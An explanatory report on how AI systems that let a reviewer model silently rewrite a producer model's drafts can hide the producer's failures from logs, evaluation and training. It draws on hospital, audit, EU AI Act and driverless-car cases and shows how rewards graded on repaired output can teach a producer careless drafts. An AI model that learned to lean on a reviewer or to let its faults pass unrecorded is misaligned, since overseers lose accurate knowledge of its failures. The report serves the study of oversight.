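| Can the clinic tell... | Final-only log | Flagged log | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the patient read? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| whether the reviewer changed the draft? | No | Yes | Yes |
| whether the draft gave a dangerous dose? | No | No | Yes |
| who left out the alcohol warning? | No | No | Yes |
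| why the reviewer made the changes? | No | No | Yes, in the reviewer's own words |

If the log kept only the final version, the clinic would see a correct dose and a missing warning, and would probably attribute both to the producer. But the producer actually got the dose wrong and included the warning.

The flag helps only a little because it looks the same whether the reviewer moved a comma or corrected a dose that was too high. An edited draft may also still contain its original error, as happened in Biro and colleagues' simulation.

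Even in a full log, the reason for a rewrite is only the reviewer's opinion, and the reviewer may describe a fault that isn't there, as Jin and Chen's models often did. The clinic needs the original to check whether the reason is correct. A reviewer who thought the alcohol warning was clutter might also record its deletion as "tidied paragraph", whereas software that compares the two texts would show the deleted sentence.

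A rejection is harder to hide than a rewrite. When a reviewer that can only approve or reject turns down a draft, the producer has to write another or the user gets nothing, so even a badly kept log is likely to have some trace of the rejection. After a silent rewrite, the log has one request and one approved answer, just as it would if the original draft had been sound.

Automatic rejection can hide a failure almost as completely as a rewrite. Verma and colleagues describe filters that discard a failing answer and prompt the model again from scratch. If such a filter stores only the answer that eventually passes, the record won't include the failure.

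### What nurses fixed and did not report

People who fix things on the spot often leave no record either. In *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals and counted 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems that got in the way of a nurse's work, such as missing medicines, information or equipment. The other 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or did not need to do.

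For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to keep caring for the patient, without telling anyone about the problem or looking into its cause. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, which solved the problem for the moment but may have left the other unit short.

Tucker and Edmondson counted any action that drew attention to the problem as doing more, and still only 7% of responses qualified. In one of these cases, a nurse phoned another unit's manager to explain how one of its special beds had ended up on the wrong floor. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

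According to PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, an earlier report on this research, from 2001, found only one instance in which anyone changed the system to stop a problem recurring. The two reports probably share some observations, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

The nurses were neither lazy nor unskilled, and Tucker and Edmondson had chosen most of the hospitals because they were known for excellent nursing. They blame a lack of spare time, managers who were rarely available, and a professional norm of coping alone. Seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

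The 93% figure covers missing supplies and information, so it is weak evidence about reviewing a colleague's work. The closest match in the study is a nurse correcting someone else's mistake, such as a diet that the previous shift had entered wrongly in the computer. Mistakes by other people made up 18% of the 28 errors, or about five cases, and the 93% doesn't include them.

The study also had no comparison group of nurses who couldn't fix problems themselves, so it can't show that the ability to repair caused the silence. One nurse did say that a problem had to be "something you can’t solve on your own" to get a manager's attention, which suggests a link. A reviewer that can rewrite content can likewise solve most problems on its own.

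Tucker and Edmondson think organisations reward the wrong behaviour. The conventional ideal employee "seamlessly" corrects other people's errors, much as a good rewriting reviewer does. They would prefer a "nosy troublemaker" who also tells the person who made the mistake, so that the organisation can learn from it.

Reporting each repair should be easier for an AI reviewer than for a nurse, because the AI can file a report in a fraction of a second and needn't worry about offending a colleague. But somebody still has to build the reporting into the system and read the reports, and they may be short of time, as the hospitals' managers were.

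### Keeping the failure after the fix

Some other fields have rules for correcting a record without losing the original error. For example, 21 CFR 11.10(e) applies to companies, such as drug makers, that keep electronic records under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete records (current text in eCFR, *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*). Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself.

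Neither a final-only log nor a flagged log would meet that standard. A full log would go further than 11.10(e), which doesn't require a reason for each change. A separate rule for laboratory studies, 21 CFR 58.130, requires the original entry to stay visible, along with the reason for the change, the date and the person responsible (quoted in FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*).

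Practice has been looser than the rule's wording. Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls 11.10(e) one of the most under-implemented requirements in the field, because many teams think logging who changed what and when is enough. The FDA announced in guidance that it did not intend to enforce the audit-trail requirement while it reconsidered the wider regulation. Rules such as 58.130 still applied, though, and FDAnews reports the view that the leniency did not cover audit trails.

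Both rules protect information that someone has already recorded. If a system passes a draft to the reviewer in memory and saves only the approved version, it may never create a record of the original to protect. A developer who wants to copy these rules therefore has to save the draft before the reviewer can change it.

Auditors keep a different kind of record, which concerns the checks that should have prevented the error. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, covers audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts correct. Under the standard, one indicator of a "material weakness" in those controls is that the auditor finds a material misstatement in the current accounts that the controls would not have detected.

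If the company corrects the figure before publishing, investors will see accurate accounts, but the auditor still has to consider whether the error reveals a weakness in the controls. Under the standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a misstatement and on how large the misstatement could be, not on whether one occurred.

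If the reviewer is like an auditor and the producer is like the company being audited, a dose the reviewer corrects is still evidence about the producer. But an auditor is outside the company, while a reviewer inside a chatbot is one of the product's own controls, and those controls have worked when it catches a bad dose. So the comparison supports recording the correction against the producer, but not necessarily against the product as a whole.

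Developers of the Linux operating system have a lighter method for small edits. Maintainers, who decide which contributions enter their part of the kernel (the core of the system), sometimes have to adjust a patch to make it fit. *Modifying Patches*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says sending every such patch back would waste time, but it also calls it "very impolite" to change a contributor's code and make them endorse the maintainer's bugs.

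The documentation recommends that the maintainer add a single line to the patch's description, between the contributor's sign-off and their own. In square brackets, the maintainer puts their name or email address and describes the change. In the documentation's example, the maintainer notes that they moved a piece of code from one file to another. The note is optional, but a maintainer may never change the original author's name.

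Such a note would have kept the producer of the painkiller reply from being blamed for the missing alcohol warning, if the reviewer had noticed deleting it. But the person who made the change writes the note as a summary, so it can leave things out. It also doesn't contain the original, although kernel contributors normally send their patches to public mailing lists, where the first version remains available.

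### What coding tools keep

Git, a version-control system, keeps every version that someone commits. The faulty code stays in the history if a reviewer commits the repair separately, but if the reviewer fixes an agent's code before the first commit, Git has no record of the faulty version.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that Git's log also doesn't show which model wrote a change or which tools it called. They propose attaching a signed statement to each commit, with links to complete logs of the AI sessions that produced it. Those logs would include the prompts, the model's replies and the results of its tool calls, so they could preserve a faulty draft that never reached a commit.

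The signature shows whether anyone has altered the statement, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting the statement or prove that the logs are complete. The field for human reviewers is optional, and in the paper's example the same person owns and reviews the change, so a record can document self-approval without preventing it. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code. Their paper describes a design but doesn't report how it performs in use.

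### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI safety components in regulated products. Many chatbots fall outside this category.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and to monitoring by the organisation using it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must at least include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

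Article 12 doesn't mention edits by an overseer. It arguably covers them anyway, because a dangerous draft is relevant to identifying risks whether or not someone repairs it. But the Act never defines the "traceability" that the logs should provide, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out. Even the minimum list for biometric systems requires a record of who verified a result but not of what they changed.

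*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* also notes that the Act treats a pipeline of several services and a model as one AI system. On that reading, a producer model and a reviewer model in the same product form a single system, and the unsafe draft is an intermediate step inside it. A company that logged only the final version could then plausibly claim that it had logged the system's output.

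Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, but it doesn't require a record when they do. It covers only human overseers, so it doesn't apply to an AI reviewer's rewrites.

Some researchers want a broader reading of Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, and proposes that systems also record "repair episodes" and who was responsible for the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more narrowly that a log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still be useless as evidence that anyone could oversee the system effectively. Both are interpretations that a regulator need not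 accept.

A draft European standard on AI logging, prEN 18229-1, may settle some of this. European standards bodies opened it to public comment until 20 August 2026.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must all comply by 2 August 2030.

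Companies needn't wait, because basic logging can take little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that spent about 32 person-hours setting up Langfuse, an open-source tool that records the inputs and outputs of language models. When a customer reported an error, the team could then trace what had happened. The logs identified the customer's organisation but not the individual overseer. Recording who the overseer was would mean changing the login and logging systems, and could conflict with overseers' privacy.

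### The case against keeping originals

Privacy is the best reason not to keep a full log. If a reviewer removes a patient's phone number from a draft reply, a full log still contains the number. It also keeps dangerous text, such as a producer's instructions for making a poison, after the reviewer has replaced them with a warning. A full log would gather the system's worst outputs in one place, where a thief or a careless employee could find them.

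The organisation can limit who reads the originals. The people who investigate failures need them, but most staff don't, and neither does the producer's next session. Limiting access means fewer people could leak the text, but it doesn't prevent a break-in that gets past the access controls.

A company can also delete the originals soon. That suits a clinic whose staff check repairs every week, but harm from a bad answer may take months to appear. The AI Act will limit how soon a company can delete them. Under Article 26, as the European Commission publishes it, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. If the original text is in those logs, a company can't simply delete it after a fortnight.

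Another option is to keep a description of the fault without the text, such as "dose too frequent, dangerous, corrected by reviewer". This records the producer's failure and contains little that anyone could misuse, but nobody can check the description afterwards. If the reviewer often rejects acceptable content, the log will contain many failures that never happened.

*Traccia* (2026) describes a logging platform that combines several of these measures. For each input and output, the platform computes a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. It removes sensitive information before storing the record, and can add the reviewer's decision, identity and comments. Someone who still has the original can use the hash to prove that it is the same text, but the hash alone doesn't reveal what the text said or what was wrong with it.

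Removing sensitive information from a record can also remove the evidence of a failure. If the failure was putting a phone number in the wrong reply, the redacted record will show only a harmless gap. To preserve the evidence, a label such as "disclosed a phone number" would have to be added to the log at the same time.

A company could keep the full text for a short period under tight access, have someone other than the reviewer confirm the label, and then delete the text. This answers most of the privacy objection and takes a modest amount of staff time. But if doctors later revise their view of what counts as a dangerous dose, nobody can reassess the old drafts.

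## Can later evaluation still see how often the producer fails?

If a company keeps only final versions, it can count the faults that reached its users, but that count depends on the reviewer as well as the producer. Let f be the share of originals that are faulty, c the reviewer's catch rate, and k the share of caught faults that the reviewer repairs correctly. Leaving regressions aside:

released fault rate = f × (1 − c × k)

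Suppose a clinic's AI system drafts 1,000 replies to patients. The clinic later switches to a cheaper producer and a better reviewer.

| | First pair (f = 10%, c = 0.80, k = 0.95) | Second pair (f = 15%, c = 0.88, k = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty originals | 100 | 150 |
| Faults caught | 80 | 132 |
| Faults repaired | 76 | about 125 |
| Faulty replies released | 24 | about 25 |

The second producer makes 50% more faults than the first, but the fault rate in released replies is almost the same. A producer with a fault rate of 2.4% and no reviewer would also release 24 faulty replies. We can't tell from the final versions alone which of these systems we have.

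This kind of coincidence may be fairly common. A team that sees more faults reaching users will probably strengthen the reviewer until the rate of released faults returns to normal, which is sensible but hides the producer's decline.

Counting edits helps a little, because the rise from 80 repairs in the first case to 132 in the second should prompt someone to ask why. But the count would rise just as much if the producer stayed the same and the reviewer started "repairing" 52 of the 900 sound replies, or about 6%. Jin and Chen saw false rejections rise by much more than that just from changing the prompt.

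### When the reviewer changes

The difference between the two producers becomes visible when something happens to the reviewer. This table shows how many faulty replies are released per 1,000.

| Reviewer | First producer | Second producer |
|---|---|---|
| Working as before | 24 | 25 |
| Replaced by one that catches 60% of faults | 43 | about 65 |
| Too busy to read half of the replies | 62 | 87 |
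| Removed | 100 | 150 |

A clinic that mistook the fault rate in released replies for the producer's own might decide that 2.5% was low enough to drop the reviewer. It would then release six times as many faulty replies as it expected. The same could happen if it moved the producer to another service without a reviewer.

The worse producer is also more likely to overload the reviewer, who has 65% more repairs to make. If each repair takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, the second system will run out of that time sooner on a busy day.

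### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Hospitals have a similar problem with models that predict which patients will get worse. If doctors treat a patient after a model's warning and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) calls such models "victims of their own success", a phrase from a 2019 paper by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh.

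Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large the distortion could get. They used a published model and real patient data, which they altered as if doctors had treated more of the patients the model flagged and had prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model stayed the same, but its AUROC, the measure of ranking used in the coding study above, fell from 0.86 to 0.24 as treatment became more common and more effective. A score below 0.5 means that the patients the model ranked as riskier tended to do better than the rest. A hospital that relied on the score alone might abandon a model that was helping doctors prevent bad outcomes.

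A clinic could misjudge its reviewer in the same way. If it compared the first reviewer's 80 correct verdicts with the final versions, 76 would look like false alarms, because those replies were sound by the time they went out. Judging by final versions therefore makes the producer look more reliable than it is and the reviewer's verdicts look less accurate than they are.

One measure that Ansari and colleagues examined, the share of patients without a warning who stayed well, was unaffected. This holds if the model influences care only through its warnings. Similarly, replies that the reviewer left alone are still the originals, so checking a sample of them gives a fair estimate of how many faults the reviewer misses. In the first case, that would be 20 faults in 920 replies if the reviewer rejected no sound replies.

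Good scores can also hide harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that offers radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours are expected to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, and the model separates them from patients with slower-growing tumours better than before.

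van Amsterdam and colleagues also studied calibration, which means that events happen as often as the model predicts. They proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, it has made no useful difference: either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it had no effect. Their proofs cover a simple case with two groups of patients, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. But they are enough to show that a steady score can't tell us by itself whether a system is doing well.

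A clinic that has stored the original reply can read what the producer wrote before the reviewer changed it. Medical treatments are harder to evaluate in this respect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate that outcome statistically. Their estimates came close to the truth in simulations, but the method depends on knowing how well the treatment works and on an untestable assumption about hidden differences between patients.

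### What the car would have done

Evaluators need more than the original output when the producer takes actions. If a reviewer changes a command that would have deleted files, the log may show the original command but not the damage it would have done. Companies that test driverless cars have the same problem when a safety driver takes over just before a possible crash.

Schwall and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by simulation in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Their report covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained person ready to take over, and another 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. After a takeover, engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the takeover, and simulated what the car would have done next. If its path overlapped with another road user's, they also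 simulated how that person would have reacted, for instance by braking after a delay.

Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, 27 in all, led to a simulated contact. There were 20 real contacts, so counting only those would have missed more than half of the total. (Waymo reports 18 actual events and 29 simulated ones because two of the real contacts would have been worse without the takeover.) Five of the eight events serious enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

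Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Their model gave one fixed reaction to each situation, while a real driver might have braked earlier or been looking at a phone. Waymo also built the models it used to judge its own cars, which creates a self-review threat.

The engineers ran each simulation on the software version that was driving at the time of the takeover, because later versions had been improved using lessons from those takeovers. A company that fed old requests to its latest producer would learn little about the version that had failed. For an AI agent, engineers could run the original command on a copy of the system and observe the effects, which should be more reliable than simulating other drivers.

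Regulators have to decide which takeovers by a self-driving car's safety driver to count. From 2014, companies testing these cars in California had to report each year on "disengagements", when the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. In April 2026, the DMV announced new rules that end these reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

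The California DMV's rules require companies to report every takeover in response to a system failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations". A company therefore can't leave out a failure because its own simulation predicted no crash. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect.

The new count has a different weakness. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis. Under that definition, a company could arguably leave out a case where the software is working normally but misjudges a gap, and the driver takes over to be safe.

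A company that logs its reviewer's work must also choose which edits to count. Counting all of them includes matters of taste, but counting only the faults the reviewer acknowledges may leave some out.

### Users only see the final version

Patients never see the originals, so only faults in the released replies can harm them. The first system sends them 24 faulty replies and the second about 25, so if the faults are equally serious, both do about the same harm today. A regulator deciding whether the service is safe enough to run this week should look at the released rate, because f would exaggerate the danger.

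I think this is right about present harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues similarly want hospitals to focus less on a model's accuracy and more on what happens to patients.

But measuring the released rate also requires an independent check. The reviewer judged every reply it approved to be sound, so someone else has to find the 24 that aren't. And the released rate applies only to the current combination of producer and reviewer. A clinic needs f to choose between producers or to predict what will happen if the reviewer is away.

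Changes in outcomes can mislead too, because other things change at the same time. In a 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. A company could likewise randomly assign clinics to a rewriting reviewer or a verdict-only reviewer, then compare the harm to patients. That would show which arrangement works better, but it wouldn't reveal f.

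### Four ways to measure the producer

| Method | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score the stored originals | f | The scorer makes mistakes |
| Plant known faults | c and k, for faults of that kind | Real faults may be harder to find |
| Have a second reviewer judge a random sample blind | f and c | Both reviewers may miss the same faults |
| Release some safe categories unedited | f in those categories, and the effect on users | Risky categories may be different |

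Scoring the originals is the most direct method, provided that the company has stored them. The scorer should not be the reviewer, whose verdicts leave out the faults it missed. Any scorer will make some errors, but we can correct for them if we know how common they are:

f = (share flagged − false rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − false rejection rate)

Suppose a scorer flags 90% of faulty originals and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If it flags 13.5% of all originals, then f, the share that are faulty, is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. Experts have to check some of the originals by hand to find the scorer's rates for faulty and sound originals.

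A clinic could test the reviewer by planting faults in 100 sound drafts, changing a dose or deleting a warning in each, and mixing the drafts in with the ordinary work. If the reviewer catches 80, c is about 0.80, with a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The clinic also knows what each draft should say, so it can check the repairs and estimate k. It must remove these drafts before they reach a patient.

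Given an estimate of c, the clinic can calculate f from the reviewer's ordinary catches. If the reviewer caught 80 real faults in 1,000 replies and c is 0.80, there were about 100 faults. But if real faults are subtler than planted ones and the reviewer catches only half of them, there were about 160. Planting too many faults could also distort the estimate by making the reviewer unusually alert.

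For a blind check, the clinic picks original replies at random and gives them to a second reviewer without the first reviewer's verdicts or edits. This avoids the "primed" checks that made double-checking weak in the children's hospital. The sample must include replies the first reviewer passed, since those contain the faults it missed.

The overlap between the two reviewers gives an estimate of how many faults both of them missed:

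total faults ≈ (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) ÷ faults found by both

Suppose the first reviewer finds 80 real faults in 1,000 originals, the second finds 75, and 60 of these are the same. Together they have found 95, and the estimated total is 80 × 75 ÷ 60 = 100, so about five remain undetected. This assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. Two copies of one model would probably miss some of the same faults, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A person or a very different model would be a better second reviewer.

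The last method is to release some originals unedited. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose something similar for medical risk scores, which need updating as patients change. In their example, a score helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Doctors would not calculate the score for a random group of women, the "holdout set", and would give them the usual care instead. Researchers could then use this group's results to update the score.

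If the holdout set is too small, the new score will be inaccurate, but every woman in the set goes without the benefit of the current score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the total harm can grow as slowly as the population to the power of two-thirds. At that rate, a population eight times as large would suffer about four times the harm. They argue that omitting a holdout set is often unethical, because an inaccurate score harms everyone. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares a random holdout set to a clinical trial but calls for careful ethical thought. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding a tool becomes harder to justify once it is part of standard care.

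A clinic has much less need to take this risk, because it can judge an original reply without sending it. Releasing replies unedited is useful mainly for learning how patients respond, such as whether they misread a reply that an expert considered clear. The clinic could do this with questions about opening hours or parking, choosing at random which replies skip the rewrite, but a producer that answers those questions reliably may still get doses wrong.

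### Rare faults need very large samples

These methods work well for a fault that occurs in one original out of ten. A clinic would need to check about 680 originals from each producer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault rate from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Suppose the fault is a potentially fatal dose that appears in one of every 10,000 originals. A random sample of 1,000 originals has about a 90% chance of containing none. If a sample of n originals contains no such fault, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. The clinic would therefore have to check about 30,000 originals without finding one to conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000. To detect a doubling of the rate, it would need about 235,000 originals from each producer.

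False alarms are an even bigger problem at these rates. If one original in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, a scorer that wrongly rejects 5% of sound originals would flag about 500 of them to find it. A small error in our estimate of that 5% would overwhelm the estimate of f.

Waymo's report had the same limitation. Schwall and colleagues write that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor contacts, but not to draw meaningful conclusions about severe ones. No severe contacts occurred, real or simulated, which by the same rule shows only that the rate was probably below about one per two million miles.

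A clinic can reduce the work by checking the replies where the fault is likely to be. If only 5% of replies mention a dose, and fatal doses appear only in those, the rate among them is one in 500, and finding no fatal dose in 1,500 of them would support the same conclusion as finding none in 30,000 chosen from all replies. The clinic should still sample some of the other 95%, in case a reply about something else contains a dose.

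## What does a model learn when its failures are rewritten?

Developers often train a model on its own past answers. If a reviewer has rewritten some of them, what the model learns depends on which version the developer trains on and which version is scored. When the reviewer corrects the dose in the painkiller reply, for example, the producer could learn to write "every six hours", learn that this is better than "every four hours", or learn nothing.

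### Training on the final version

In supervised training, the developer gives the model a request and a target answer, then adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. If the target is the reviewer's final version, the producer learns to write the corrected answer itself. It will write "every six hours" more often, which is useful if the reviewer is ever unavailable.

But the producer copies the rest of the final version as well. If the reviewer dropped the alcohol warning while fixing the dose, the producer learns to omit the warning. If the reviewer missed a fault, training reinforces it. The data also don't show that "four" was wrong, so that answer becomes less likely only because another becomes more likely.

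An early example with language models is *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They gave a model requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it, repeating the last two steps four times. They then trained a model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, so that its first answers would be safer.

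The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. A separate scoring model rated the answers less harmful but also less helpful after each round of rewriting. A model trained on such rewrites could therefore become less helpful as well as less harmful.

Later methods also use a safeguard to produce training data and then remove the safeguard. In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues had a model write answers with safety rules in its prompt. They kept the answers that another model rated highly and trained on them with the rules removed from the prompt.

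### Training on both versions

A developer who has kept the original can train on the pair and mark the original as worse. A common method is direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It increases this margin:

margin = log(P(final) ÷ P₀(final)) − log(P(original) ÷ P₀(original))

P is the chance that the model now writes a given text, and P₀ is the chance before this training began. The margin grows if the final version becomes more likely or the original less likely, so this method directly trains the model not to write "every four hours".

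However, the margin also grows if both versions become less likely and the original's probability falls faster. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues found in *Smaug* (2024) that this happens, especially when the two texts are nearly identical, as they are after a light edit. To counter this, they add a term that penalises the model if the better text becomes less likely than it was before training.

The pair also doesn't show which of the reviewer's changes mattered. Here the preferred reply has the right dose but no alcohol warning, so the producer may learn that warnings are bad. If the reviewer damaged a sound reply while trying to fix it, the producer learns to prefer the damaged version. A developer could reduce both problems by making a separate pair for each change and having someone other than the reviewer check each pair.

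Edits can also teach a system without retraining the model. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues had a model use a user's edits to infer a written description of what that user wanted, and added the description to later prompts. This reduced how much simulated users had to edit. A person can read the description and delete a bad lesson such as "leave out warnings", which is much harder once training has changed the model.

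### Rewarding the final version

In reinforcement learning, the model tries answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose the grader gives a reply 1 point if the dose is right and 0 if it is wrong. The producer writes either a safe draft ("six") or an unsafe one ("four").

| What the grader scores | Safe draft earns | Unsafe draft earns | Difference |
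|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The final version, after a reviewer who repairs 76% of faults | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| The final version, after a reviewer who repairs every fault | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, minus 0.3 for each intervention | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If p is the chance that the producer writes the unsafe draft, a simple form of this training pushes it towards the safe draft with a strength of:

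p × (1 − p) × (reward for the safe draft − reward for the unsafe draft)

With a perfect reviewer, the last term is zero, so nothing penalizes the producer for an unsafe draft. A better reviewer therefore protects patients more, but the producer learns less from its failures.

The producer may even get worse if safe drafts take more effort. Suppose the grader deducts 0.05 for the time it takes to look up the leaflet. If a perfect reviewer corrects every mistake before grading, a careful draft scores 0.95 and a careless one scores 1, so training favours careless drafts.

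A penalty for each intervention restores the difference, but only if the reviewer can tell good drafts from bad. Again using c for the catch rate and k for the repair rate, and ignoring regressions:

difference = (1 − c × k) + penalty × (c − false rejection rate)

In one of Jin and Chen's runs, GPT-4o caught every buggy program but also rejected about 71% of the correct ones. With a reviewer like that, a penalty of 0.3 would add only about 0.09 to the difference. The producer would also lose points for most of its sound work and might learn to write whatever the reviewer leaves alone.

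### What robots learn behind a filter

The best evidence comes from robots, most of them simulated. Like a reviewer that rewrites content, a safety filter checks each action a robot proposes and replaces the dangerous ones, for instance by turning a drone away from a wall.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem in the third row of the table "action aliasing". Many unsafe actions lead to the same safe replacement, so they earn the same reward, however dangerous they were. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction.

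The developer also has to decide what to record when the filter intervenes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared four options, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. The table gives the results for a drone that had to hold a steady position.

| What the training record contains | Result |
|---|---|
| The original action, with the reward the replacement earned | Worked much better with random safe replacements than with smallest-possible corrections |
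| The same, minus a penalty | Highest reward and fewest interventions |
| The replacement, with its reward | Helped if the filter made the smallest possible correction, hurt if it picked a random safe action |
| Both the penalised original and the replacement | Same pattern as recording the replacement alone |

The first option credits the unsafe action with the reward that the repaired action earned. The results for the third suggest that a learner benefits more from a small correction than from an unrelated substitute. Krasowski and colleagues think this is because a random replacement is further from anything the learner would have done itself. If the same is true of text, training on a reply in which the reviewer changed "four" to "six" should work better than training on one the reviewer wrote from scratch.

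In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight with a safety filter in place, penalizing it each time the filter corrected it. They then scored its flying out of 250, both with and without the filter.

| Size of penalty | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
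| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone flew well with the filter and very badly without it. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed that dependence on average and lowered the filtered score by less than 2%, but the unfiltered results varied much more from flight to flight.

These scores measure how closely the drone followed its path, not how safely it flew. Without the filter, every version broke the safety limits, although versions with larger penalties did so less often. The task made violations likely because the path ran slightly outside the limits. Still, good performance without a reviewer doesn't show that a producer is safe without one.

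A proportional penalty is also harder to set for text. A large correction to a drone's flight usually means that the proposed action was very unsafe. In text, changing "four" to "six" may prevent an overdose even though it alters only one word, and tidying a paragraph may alter many words without preventing any harm. A penalty based on the amount of editing would mostly train the producer to match the reviewer's style, so the developer would need to base it on the seriousness of the fault.

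### Missing experience

Filters also keep the learner out of dangerous situations, so it never learns how to get out of them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained robots to cross a shared space without colliding. When they trained a policy (a robot's learned rule for choosing actions) using a standard algorithm with a filter in place, the robots crashed in 98% of test runs once the filter was removed.

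The researchers train the policy on the safe actions that the robots carried out, not the unsafe ones they proposed. But those records contain few near-collisions, because the filter prevented them. So the researchers also generate dangerous situations, which the robots never have to enter, run the filter on each one, and train the policy to copy its output.

In 1,800 test runs without a filter, policies that could sense only their surroundings had no collisions. By the rule of three used above, their true collision rate on those courses is probably below about 0.17%. But policies that could see the whole scene collided in about 7% to 8% of runs in the hardest layout.

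A chatbot's developer could do something similar by writing requests likely to make the producer recommend a dangerous dose, asking the reviewer to answer them, and training the producer on those answers. But the robots' filter calculates safety from known positions and speeds, while a reviewer of medical advice can be wrong about what is safe.

### Keeping the filter

A company that never removes the reviewer may not need a producer that is safe on its own. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training behind a perfect filter does not lower long-run performance. A learner that does as well as possible behind the filter earns as much reward as the best safe learner could, provided the same filter stays on afterwards. In tests with a simulated car, a filter with strict guarantees allowed no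 safety violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and performance matched or beat that of the unfiltered methods.

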